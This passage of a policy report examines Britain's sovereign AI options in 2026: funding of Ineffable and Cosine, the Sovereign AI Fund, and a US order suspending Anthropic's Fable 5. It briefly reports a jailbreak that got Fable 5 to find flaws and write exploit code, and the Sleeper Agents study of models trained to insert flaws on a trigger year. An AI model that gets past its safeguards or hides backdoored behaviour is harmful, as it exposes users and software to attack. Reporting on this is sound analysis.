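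Aleph Alpha had sympathetic ministers, industrial shareholders and public customers before it had a leading model, while Mistral gained most of these after it had one. The clearest difference at the start was that Aleph Alpha's founders, unlike Mistral's, had not led work on a model like Chinchilla or Llama. Aleph Alpha's failure alone can't prove that this difference was decisive, but it shows that patriotic customers are not enough to make a company a leading model developer.

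### Which advantages came before success

| | France | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding talent | Researchers from DeepMind and Meta in Paris | Laboratories at LG and Naver, returning academics | DeepMind and universities, but most founders of model developers left |
| First investors | American venture capital, French business owners, Bpifrance | Industrial groups and internet companies | Mostly American venture capital |
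| Anchor customers | Airbus, ASML, the French state | Companies in the same group | Large firms that buy foreign models |
| Industrial electricity per kWh | about 18¢ | about 13¢ | about 33¢ |
| Main state support | Promotion and contracts from 2023, larger public investment in 2026 | Contest from 2025, frontier project from 2027 | Public computing from 2025, Sovereign AI fund from 2026 |

Mistral had its founders and American investors from the beginning. In South Korea, LG's money and Naver's engineers came about five years before the contest. LG released EXAONE 4.0 before the ministry chose its teams, so the contest's subsidised chips cannot explain that model. The chips probably explain part of the jump to larger models in 2026, especially at Upstage.

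Cheap electricity contributed little to either country's start. Mistral trained its first models on rented and borrowed computers, some of them outside France. The saving was small even for Large 4. If each chip used 2 kilowatts, including cooling, training took about 11 million kWh, and that electricity would have cost roughly $1.6 million more in Britain than in France at the prices in the table. Electricity prices will matter more if Mistral fills a 1.4-gigawatt campus, but by then it will already be an established company.

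In early 2023, Britain had close equivalents of what France had. London had more researchers from DeepMind than Paris did, and Lightspeed had already invested in London. But no team with experience of training language models chose to start a company in London then. Three people did so in Paris, so chance may explain much of the difference between the two countries, and French policy may explain less than its admirers suppose. French institutions had still helped to train the three founders and to attract Meta and DeepMind to Paris.

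South Korea's advantages would be much harder to copy. No British policy could create a company like Naver or LG within a few years, and the government can't order HSBC to pay for a laboratory.

Later support can help a developer stay independent. At about the age when DeepMind sold itself to Google, Mistral needed much more money, which ASML and then Samsung supplied without taking over the company. A British equivalent would have needed such investors too, though they need not have been British, since neither ASML nor Samsung is French.

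## Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine: British attempts of 2026

In 2026, two London companies announced plans for AI far more general than anything a British-owned firm had released. Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a system that can learn almost anything from its own experience. Cosine is developing a large language model, Lumen Sovereign, for British banks, defence companies and telecoms operators. Neither had published results by early December.

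### Learning by trial and reward

David Silver led the research behind AlphaGo at DeepMind and left in January 2026 to run Ineffable. The company's mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence" by creating a "superlearner", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, its law firm.

Language models start by learning to predict the next token in text that people have written. Ineffable relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The program usually tries to maximise the total

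G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In Go, every reward is zero until the end of the game, when a win earns +1 and a loss −1. The program therefore has to play a huge number of games to learn which of its moves helped.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of Go. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That older version had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples, but their absence does not explain the whole improvement, because it also had a better network design.

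Other developers use reinforcement learning too, but mostly to improve models that have already learned from text, as DeepSeek did with R1. Silver wants systems to learn much more from experience. *Sovereign AI Fund Backs Ineffable Intelligence* (Jenkins-Smalley, 2026) states that Ineffable's systems will find new solutions without training exclusively on existing data, so they may still use some human material.

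It is uncertain whether the method will work outside games. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and programs can play practice games quickly. A drug trial takes years, and a simulated patient is only as accurate as the biology it is based on. Even some games were too complicated to learn from scratch. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human players because random play rarely produces a sensible strategy.

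Three of AlphaStar's researchers, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, are among six people who have joined Ineffable as "cofounders", Kahn (2026) reported in September in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Of the other three, Lasse Espeholt also came from DeepMind, Alexandre Laterre had been head of research at InstaDeep, another London AI company, and Heather Gorham came from Flying Fish, one of Ineffable's first investors.

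### Foreign money and rented chips

Ineffable's $1.1 billion round in April was the largest first round any European company had raised. The American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led it, and Lightspeed had earlier backed Stability AI and Mistral. UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* (2026) also lists Nvidia, Google, Index, EQT, Evantic, Flying Fish, DST Global and BOND as investors.

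The British state supplied a small share of the round. The British Business Bank invested $20 million (Muvija M, Reuters), or 1.8%. The Sovereign AI Fund, the government's venture fund for AI companies, does not disclose individual investments but typically puts in £1 million to £10 million. If it invested £10 million, the two together supplied about 3%. Nvidia's venture arm reportedly supplied at least $250 million, or 23% (Quartz, 2026).

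The valuation of $5.1 billion includes the new money, so the new investors together bought

1.1 / 5.1 ≈ 22%

of the company. Silver, the staff and earlier backers hold the rest, in proportions that the company has not published. Ineffable could therefore be mostly British-owned for now, although nearly all of its cash came from abroad. It will probably have to sell more shares as it grows.

Ineffable's funding round is good evidence that a London company can raise enough to start. Investors gave Ineffable more than ten times what Stability AI raised in 2022, even though Ineffable had no product. But few founders have Silver's record, so a less famous team could not count on similar funding. The round also fits the pattern in British growth capital, where foreign investors supply most of the money in the largest deals.

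In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner and said it would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Ineffable still had no product, and the company has not announced one since. Google is now Ineffable's investor, supplier and competitor, as it is Anthropic's. Five of Ineffable's seven cofounders, including Silver, used to work for Google. Some of the money Google and Nvidia invested will return to them as sales.

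Ineffable's $1.1 billion would rent 550 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, a little over twice what xAI needed to train Grok 4. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every ten days in the third quarter of 2026. Ineffable can afford serious experiments, but it can't keep up with the leading developers unless its method needs much less computing power than theirs.

### Cosine and its partners

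On 8 June 2026, Cosine, which makes AI tools for programmers, announced Lumen Sovereign, a model that customers will be able to run on their own servers, including those with no connection to outside networks. Its partners include BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems, Babcock and the London Stock Exchange Group. Vodafone's business division joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*.

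Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the partners signed memoranda of understanding, which normally state an intention and do not commit anyone to buy. The partners will help to define the model's uses, security and governance. Aleph Alpha also had well-known industrial partners before it had a leading model, and it still fell behind. The partnership does give Cosine access to people who know what a bank or a shipyard needs. HSBC already buys from Mistral, so it is evidently willing to use a non-American model.

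Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) sets a training budget of 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI. About a third will go to software engineering and the rest to work such as cybersecurity tests, money-laundering checks and clinical trial coordination. The budget equals less than four days of the machine's time, which would cost about $1 million to rent.

### Does Lumen Sovereign start from another company's model?

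On the day of the announcement, FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) reported that Cosine would build Lumen Sovereign from scratch. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026), published the same day, contrasted it with models adapted from "an existing open-source checkpoint", meaning a saved set of weights.

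Cosine's technical plan suggests that the company would start from an existing model rather than train one from scratch. The company wrote that it would "upcycle" a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture to a larger size. In upcycling, a developer normally copies parts of a trained model to create more experts, then continues training so that the copies specialise. Cosine also planned "continual pre-training", which is further training of a model that has already learned from text, and "instruction recovery", which restores a model's ability to follow instructions after such training has damaged it. Instruction recovery would be needed only if the starting model could already follow instructions.

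The budget points the same way. At the speed assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, 500,000 chip-hours provide

500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* describes an intermediate version with a trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion are active for each token. If Cosine spent the entire budget on reading text, the model could train on

7.2 × 10^23 / (6 × 49.2 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^12 tokens

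or about a sixth of what DeepSeek used for V3, a smaller model. Mistral's Large 4 is almost exactly the size of Cosine's planned model, and its training took roughly 28 times as much compute.

Cosine has adapted another company's model before. Its Lumen Outpost, released in April, is a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, as Cosine's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026) acknowledges.

| | Lumen Outpost | Lumen Sovereign (planned) |
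|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Kimi K2.6, from China | Not named |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion at an intermediate stage |
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | 49.2 billion |
| Specialised experts | 384, with 8 chosen per token | 192 to 256, with 6 chosen per token |
| Availability | Weights published in April 2026 | Early access for partners planned for late 2026, sale for early 2027 |

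Kimi K2.6 is an unlikely base for Lumen Sovereign because it already has a trillion parameters and more experts than Cosine plans to use. Cosine could have trained a smaller base model of its own, but it has not described one. The most likely explanation is that Lumen Sovereign starts from another developer's open weights, and that the press reports mistook its new training data, which Cosine says it built itself, for a new model.

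A British bank could still run such a model without a foreign company's permission, so Cosine's argument about control would still hold. But much of the model's ability would come from abroad, and Cosine would need another foreign release to build a successor as cheaply. South Korea's science ministry considered this kind of dependence important enough to remove Naver from its contest for using Alibaba's weights in a single component.

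Cosine's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) described the project as still in its design phase on 1 July and due for completion by the end of the year. Cosine had published no test results for Lumen Sovereign by early December, so outsiders could not yet compare it with Mistral's Large 4 or the best Chinese models.

### Other new laboratories

Ross Taylor's London company, General Reasoning, also works on reinforcement learning. The AlphaGo researcher Thore Graepel launched Metis Reasoning in London in October with a team of 12. The company is designing AI that stores its knowledge, and its confidence in each claim, where users can inspect them, according to Constantin's *Metis Reasoning* (2026). Outside London, Flower Labs released a model in September and presented itself as an alternative to the Silicon Valley companies, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model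 "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A company's claim that its own model is competitive is weak evidence, as Mistral's scores on the rebuilt index showed.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

The government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund began operating in April 2026. It buys shares in young AI companies on commercial terms, alongside private investors. James Wise, its chair, runs it with Joséphine Kant, a former venture investor at Y Combinator. Most investments are between £5 million and £10 million, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026).

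The fund also gives companies things that a private investor can't easily provide:

- Computing time: up to a million chip-hours, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3. DIGIT reports that the fund gets first refusal on future investments in some of the recipients.
- Visas: decisions within one working day. The fund covers the costs, which Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts at £3,000 to £14,000 per person.
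- Customers: awards and contracts of up to £10 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. In a separate £100 million competition, the fund will act as an early customer for companies with working prototypes.

The contracts could give a start-up the kind of large early customer that Graphcore lacked. The computing time has attracted the most visible demand. The fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that much if it did nothing else. Because the computing time was free, applicants had good reason to ask for a lot, and the total probably exceeds what they would have bought. The government doubled the fund's share of public computing time in June.

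Rachel Reeves, chancellor at the time, said in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves' speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the fund had by then made three equity investments and given computing time to six companies. Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* now lists five holdings. The investment in the chip designer Fractile followed in November.

| Company | Work |
|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | General AI that learns from experience |
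| Callosum | Infrastructure for running AI |
| Olix | AI chips |
| CuspAI | Design of new materials |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery |
| Fractile | AI chips |

Only Ineffable is trying to build general-purpose AI. Google's parent company founded Isomorphic Labs as an offshoot of DeepMind, so the fund's definition of a British company does not require British ownership.

HM Treasury announced an extra £60 million on 24 October 2026. If all of it goes to the fund, the total will be £560 million, or about $730 million. The next table compares this total with other sums, some covering one year and others several.

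| Spending | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund, including the extra £60 million | 0.7 |
| South Korea's planned frontier project | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's research and development in 2025 | 19.2 |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 | 50 |

At its budgeted rate, OpenAI would spend the entire fund on compute in a little over five days, and the extra £60 million in about 14 hours. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that British technology executives asked the government in September for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. That is about 36 times the enlarged fund, but only around half of OpenAI's compute budget for one year.

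Wise has answered complaints that the investments are small by arguing that they can change a company's course. This is plausible for a company with a dozen employees, which could hire several researchers for £5 million and run its first large experiments on Isambard-AI. It is much less plausible for Ineffable, which would have raised over $1 billion without the state. Sovereign AI (2026) justifies that investment by citing Silver's record and the chance of systems that learn beyond human data. These may be good reasons to own part of Ineffable, but they don't show that it needs public money.

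The fund has never been large enough to pay for a frontier developer, and its managers do not claim otherwise. For foundation models, they look for new designs "that don't require hyperscaler budgets". The success of that strategy depends on whether a small company can still discover something important.

### Does a new direction cost billions?

Taylor argued in June 2026 that a company needs billions to scale a model but not to show that a new approach works. If Taylor is right, Britain can afford to start frontier developers even though it can't match OpenAI's spending.

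Past discoveries mostly support this. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, and their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips. That is 672 chip-hours, which a university could afford. Chinchilla was much larger, but its final training run took about

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Isambard-AI could repeat the training run for DeepMind's Chinchilla model with about 410,000 chip-hours, less than half of the fund's largest grant. DeepMind also had to train over 400 other models before it knew what to try, and its chips in 2022 were slower.

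A small team can develop capable models by building on someone else's work. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian information company, recently developed its Thomson models with help from researchers at Imperial College London. The *Thomson Technical Report* lists a technical team of no more than three dozen people, with at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. At an assumed $5 an hour per chip, two and a half times the H100 price used above, renting all 368 would cost about $16 million a year. The team started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and trained them further, while trying to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

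This supports a weaker claim than Taylor's, because Alibaba had already paid for the original models. In Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, one of the researchers says spending a billion dollars to build a model from scratch "might just produce something that is competitive". The low cost of DeepSeek's R1 also supports only the weaker claim, because R1 started from V3.

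Some discoveries also appear only at a large scale. OpenAI found in 2020 that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, while much smaller versions did this poorly. A company that had tested only the small versions might have abandoned the idea. GPT-3 would be cheap to train now, but finding the next such ability may require training a larger model than anyone else has tried. Grok 4 used over 800 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so a result at Chinchilla's scale is less convincing than it was in 2022.

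How much the first proof costs makes an enormous difference to the Sovereign AI Fund. Suppose each new direction has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others. If £10 million is enough to test one, £500 million pays for 50 tests, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If a test costs £500 million, the fund can afford one, with a 5% chance of success. The real odds are unknown, and companies that share a mistaken assumption can fail together. But the example shows why Taylor's claim matters more to the fund than the size of OpenAI's budget.

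Ineffable fits poorly with Taylor's claim, since it raised $1.1 billion to prove a new direction. It may have raised more than it needs, because investors compete to back famous founders and the money helps it hire people whom Google and Meta also want. But learning from experience uses a lot of computing power, as AlphaZero's practice games did, and the real world is much harder to simulate than chess. Metis will be a cheaper test of Taylor's claim if its 12 people produce a convincing result.

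Taylor's argument is sound for ideas that show their value in small experiments, and Britain has enough money and computing power to test many of them. But it leaves open how a British company would pay for the next stage before richer rivals adopted its idea. Google's researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, based on that design, a year later.

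## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, and whether Britain needs its own

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026 (10:21 pm in London), Anthropic received an American order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This cut Britain off from two of the most capable AI models in the world, and neither Ineffable nor Cosine had a comparable model on sale. The order was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

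### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of one model, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans. The table is based on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

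| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Some American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Some American organisations, with talks about adding others |

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that officials feared users could reach the more powerful cybersecurity abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, who had got Fable 5 to identify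 several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same attack code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) objected that Anthropic had described its model as exceptionally dangerous and then dismissed the jailbreak as trivial. The two claims are compatible if, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak only got Fable 5 to do routine tasks that it normally blocks as a precaution.

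The June order may also have been partly political. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in dispute for months over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Any link between that dispute and the order is speculation.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give American officials more early access to future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes the return of Fable 5 to nationality checks, but Anthropic's account mentions none.

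### What British users lost

Downing Street spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for Britain alone, and they later lifted those on Fable 5 for everyone.

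There is little documented harm in Britain. Taylor's *What happens if America shuts off your AI* quotes a post by Al Carns, a Labour MP, who wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Carns names none of them in the quoted post. Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, described to SC Magazine UK a conversation with the British head of a large cloud company about how automated processes at many organisations had stopped without warning because they always used the newest model. The magazine also mentions a lawsuit by Legion, a legal AI start-up, but the developers who lost access were in Canada.

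The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few businesses could have come to depend on it. Customers could go back to Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, or use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Any that lost money may have had no remedy, because most AI suppliers' contracts let the supplier suspend a service to comply with regulations, according to Mishcon de Reya.

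The AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had the most at stake of any public body. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Holly (2026), in *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, complained that the order would lock out the institute's engineers simply because they were not American.

The institute's position got worse after the controls ended. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). British officials suspect that the American government was involved, according to *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026). Britain lost early knowledge of a model that could matter for its cyber defences, knowledge that an older model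 can't provide.

### One release behind

The June order shows that the American government can withdraw a commercial model from British customers within hours, over a concern unrelated to Britain. In another case later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reported that those limits lasted twelve days.

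But neither case is evidence that the United States would cut Britain off from all its models. British users of Fable 5 had to go back one release, and so did Americans. The greater worry is repetition, which could keep British firms a step behind their American rivals, as Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, argued. Suppose a new model came out every two months and foreigners always had to wait 19 days for it. British firms would then be one release behind for

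19 / 61 ≈ 31%

of the time. A bank summarising documents might hardly notice, but a security team racing to repair flaws before attackers find them would.

The best Chinese models were about six months behind the frontier at the time, so a British company usually lost less by going back to Opus 4.8 than by switching to an open-weight Chinese model. An open-weight model would have been the better choice only if the order had also covered older American models.

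Britain may also have benefited from the order's clumsiness. The order shut out American companies too, so they had their own reasons to want it lifted. If Anthropic can check nationality by the time of the next order, only foreigners will lose access. But the administration wants to export American AI, and Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, warns that such restrictions make this harder. The administration therefore has some reason not to frighten foreign customers again.

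### What sovereignty would require

British politicians disagree about what sovereign technology is. According to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a member of the science committee suggested in a March 2026 Commons debate that it was technology a foreign power could not switch off. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, agreed that control mattered but also cited a looser definition, the capacity to make informed choices.

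The government's policy relied on leverage, the idea that Britain can have sovereign capability without owning the whole supply chain. After the June order, Onwurah said leverage might not be enough, Computer Weekly reported. Her committee asked ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability against dependence on trusted partners and wider alliances, according to Pinsent Masons.

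By the stricter definition, even a data centre in Britain may not be sovereign. Oxford researchers told Parliament in July that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only 0.1%, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. Foreign cloud companies operate most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that manages the servers, and could make the machines unusable from abroad. If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, as Stanford HAI estimated, 0.1% of that is about 17,000, or three times the capacity of Isambard-AI.

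No plausible British policy would end all dependence on other countries, since the chips would still come from abroad. But some forms of dependence can cause harm faster than others. A foreign government can cut off access to a rented model within hours. If it bans chip exports, the chips already in Britain keep working for years, though they fall behind newer ones. A downloaded model also keeps working, but its owner has to wait for someone to publish a better one.

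### Kendall's case for British companies at the frontier

In July 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, published *24 Months*, an essay arguing that Britain needs world-leading AI companies of its own. One reason was growth. She wrote that Britain had good scientists and early companies in previous technology waves, but many of the companies were sold early or moved abroad, and the profits went elsewhere. She also wanted companies that "answer to Britain", because her department was struggling to regulate social media firms that had all developed in other countries.

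Kendall's argument about security is the most relevant to the June suspension. She wrote that a country gives up part of its defence if it depends on others to run, test and protect its most advanced AI. To avoid this, she wanted Britain to have more computing capacity and the government to buy more from British firms. She also hoped to build a British company worth a trillion pounds.

None of the companies she praised, such as Wayve and Fractile, had a general-purpose model that could have replaced Fable 5 in June. A British frontier developer would have helped if it ran its model on servers outside American control. Few developers could meet that condition, since even Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power from other companies. The cost would also recur every year, and it would be absurd to spend as much as OpenAI does just to avoid using a slightly older model for 19 days.

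Economic growth is a better argument than security for a British frontier developer, because a successful one would eventually cover its costs from sales, whether or not America ever restricted a model again. Security needs could be met more cheaply, because the armed forces need a capable model that they can run and inspect on their own machines, and a foreign company could have trained it.

Kendall's historical example is also better evidence that public investment can help an industry grow than that it can keep the industry under British control. In the 1970s the government invested in Inmos, a Bristol chip company, and she credits former Inmos staff with helping to build Arm. Arm grew out of Acorn, a Cambridge computer maker, so only part of the credit is due to Inmos. The state sold Inmos in 1984, and the main owner of Arm, the industry's most valuable company, is now Japanese.

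### The request for £20 billion

On 30 September 2026 a group of technology executives asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years. Signatories included Cosine, BT, PA Consulting, Kainos and HPE (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). They argued that countries without their own computing power and models risk depending on decisions made elsewhere. The money would pay for computing capacity, power, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and important industries. They also wanted financial backing for models developed under British leadership, and faster public procurement.

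Many of the signatories could expect to gain. Cosine is developing Lumen Sovereign, BT sells networks, and HPE, an American company, built Isambard-AI. Their commercial interest is a reason to ask what the country would get for the money, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

If half of the £20 billion went on chips at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, it would buy

$13 billion / $30,000 ≈ 430,000

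or about a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Newer chips would probably provide more computing power for the same price. This would be enough to run existing open-weight models for the whole public sector and to train large new ones, though much of the spending would go to Nvidia. In June such capacity would have kept British services running if America had withdrawn far more than two models. It would not have provided a model as good as Fable 5, since no British developer had one to run.

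Whether £20 billion is too much depends on how likely and how costly a serious cut-off would be. Treated purely as insurance, the spending is worthwhile if

p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly chance of a serious cut-off, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the loss that the spending prevents, and C is the yearly cost. The signatories' request comes to £4 billion a year. With a 5% yearly chance of a cut-off and half of the loss prevented, L would have to exceed

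£4 billion / (0.05 × 0.5) = £160 billion

or around 5% of Britain's yearly output. The June suspension did nothing like that much damage. A long withdrawal of all American models might, once businesses and public services rely on them for most of their work.

The £20 billion includes procurement guarantees and co-investment, so taxpayers would not give all of it away, and the computing capacity would be useful even if no cut-off came. But these benefits support building in stages more than committing the whole sum at once, because the likely damage from a cut-off will become clearer as more organisations adopt AI.

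### Building on other countries' open models

The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), published three months before the June order, argued that building a British frontier model would be a mistake because Britain cannot match American and Chinese spending. The institute instead proposed a national open-source AI laboratory that would adapt other developers' open-weight models for British hospitals and scientists, prepare public data for training, and build tools for government departments to share. The laboratory would grow out of the government's existing AI team and have a small technical core, which suggests a modest cost, though the institute gave no figure.

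Some of this work would have helped in June, because a department with shared testing tools and a standard way of connecting to models can switch suppliers quickly. That would have prevented the silent failures Upadhyaya described. Being able to switch also protects against any other interruption, including an ordinary technical fault, and doesn't require Britain to train a large model.

The institute is less convincing when it treats open models like other open-source software, which it says was worth £46.5 billion to Britain in 2020. Programmers anywhere can read, repair and update an open-source program's code. An open-weight model is a finished set of numbers, and replacing it with a better one takes a new training run and often months of research. A British laboratory could maintain its open-source software indefinitely, but it would still need a foreign developer to publish the next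 model. The institute also wrote that open models were rapidly catching up with closed ones, but Artificial Analysis's rebuilt index put the strongest open-weight model 12 points behind the leader in October.

Nick Clegg told City AM in the spring of 2026 that Britain should run open-weight models on its own infrastructure, with no data link to an American server. He noted that the leading ones were Chinese and said he "would not be particularly squeamish" about using them. Clegg is on the board of Nscale, which could sell the necessary data-centre space.

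A single organisation could do this quite cheaply. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen chips would just hold it, so two standard servers with eight chips each would be enough to run it. At $2 per chip-hour, a year would cost

16 × $2 × 8,760 ≈ $280,000

plus the staff to look after it. A busy organisation would need more servers, but a large bank or hospital group could certainly afford them.

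The American order in June would not have affected a British hospital running such a model, but neither would it have affected one renting Opus 4.8. Clegg's proposal is therefore insurance against a much wider cut-off, and it is cheap enough to make sense as a backup. If it had replaced American models, most users would have been six months behind in order to avoid an occasional delay of weeks.

Local copies also keep any behaviour their developers trained into them. Clegg mentioned poor answers about the Tiananmen massacre, but concealed behaviour would be more dangerous. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done the same. But a British agency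 could not rule it out by testing a model with ordinary questions, so it would need to check the code the model writes and restrict what the model can do on its network.

Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models' weights. Existing copies would still run, but a year later they would be about eighteen months behind the frontier if progress continued at the same pace. Prospect, a British magazine, observed after the June order that AI sovereignty is currently likely to be built on Chinese code. Mistral's Large 4 is a French alternative, but it is well behind the best Chinese models.

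### Capacity, leverage and allies

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) mainly argues that energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories will limit Britain's gains from AI more than access to particular models will. It recommends easing those constraints, using health data safely, and keeping enough computing capacity under British control for "critical inference", meaning AI work that the country needs to run without interruption.

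A rough calculation suggests that this capacity is affordable. Suppose 500,000 public employees each use 100,000 tokens a day on a model with 32 billion active parameters, the same number as Kimi K2.6. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the daily total is

500,000 × 100,000 × 2 × 32 × 10^9 = 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one. If each H100 manages 4 × 10^13 useful operations per second, a tenth of the training speed assumed for Isambard-AI, the work needs about 930 chips. Most requests would come during office hours, so the government might need three times as many, or about 2,800. That is half the number in Isambard-AI, and renting them would cost roughly $50 million a year. AI agents that work for hours on their own could require several times as many chips, but the cost would still be tiny compared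 with a frontier developer's.

These chips would be American, and the model would probably be Chinese or French. But if both were in Britain and British staff ran the control software, a foreign government could not stop them overnight. Of all the proposals, this gives the most protection per pound against a sudden cut-off. It would not have restored Fable 5 in June, and it would not give the AI Security Institute access to unreleased models.

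Leverage is meant to solve that problem, but it worked poorly in 2026. Chatham House wrote in July that the institute gave Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement. Britain's best-known asset in the supply chain, Arm, belongs mostly to SoftBank, so ministers can't easily use it in negotiations. Leverage might work better if several countries bargained together, and Chatham House recommends pooling demand and technology with allies.

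The Oxford researchers would go further and build advanced models through an international consortium, following the example of the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. They suggest Canada, France, Japan and South Korea as partners. Together with Britain, these countries' economies are about half the size of America's, so if each contributed 0.1% of its output, the consortium would have roughly $15 billion a year. That is less than OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 but over four times the budget of South Korea's whole frontier project. With good researchers, the consortium might match the best Chinese developers, which have managed with less money than the Americans.

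A consortium's model would have kept working in June if its members ran it on their own servers. They would still need Nvidia's chips to train the next version. They would also have to agree on where to put the data centres, whether Mistral and LG should get the contracts, and whether one member could block the others from using the result.
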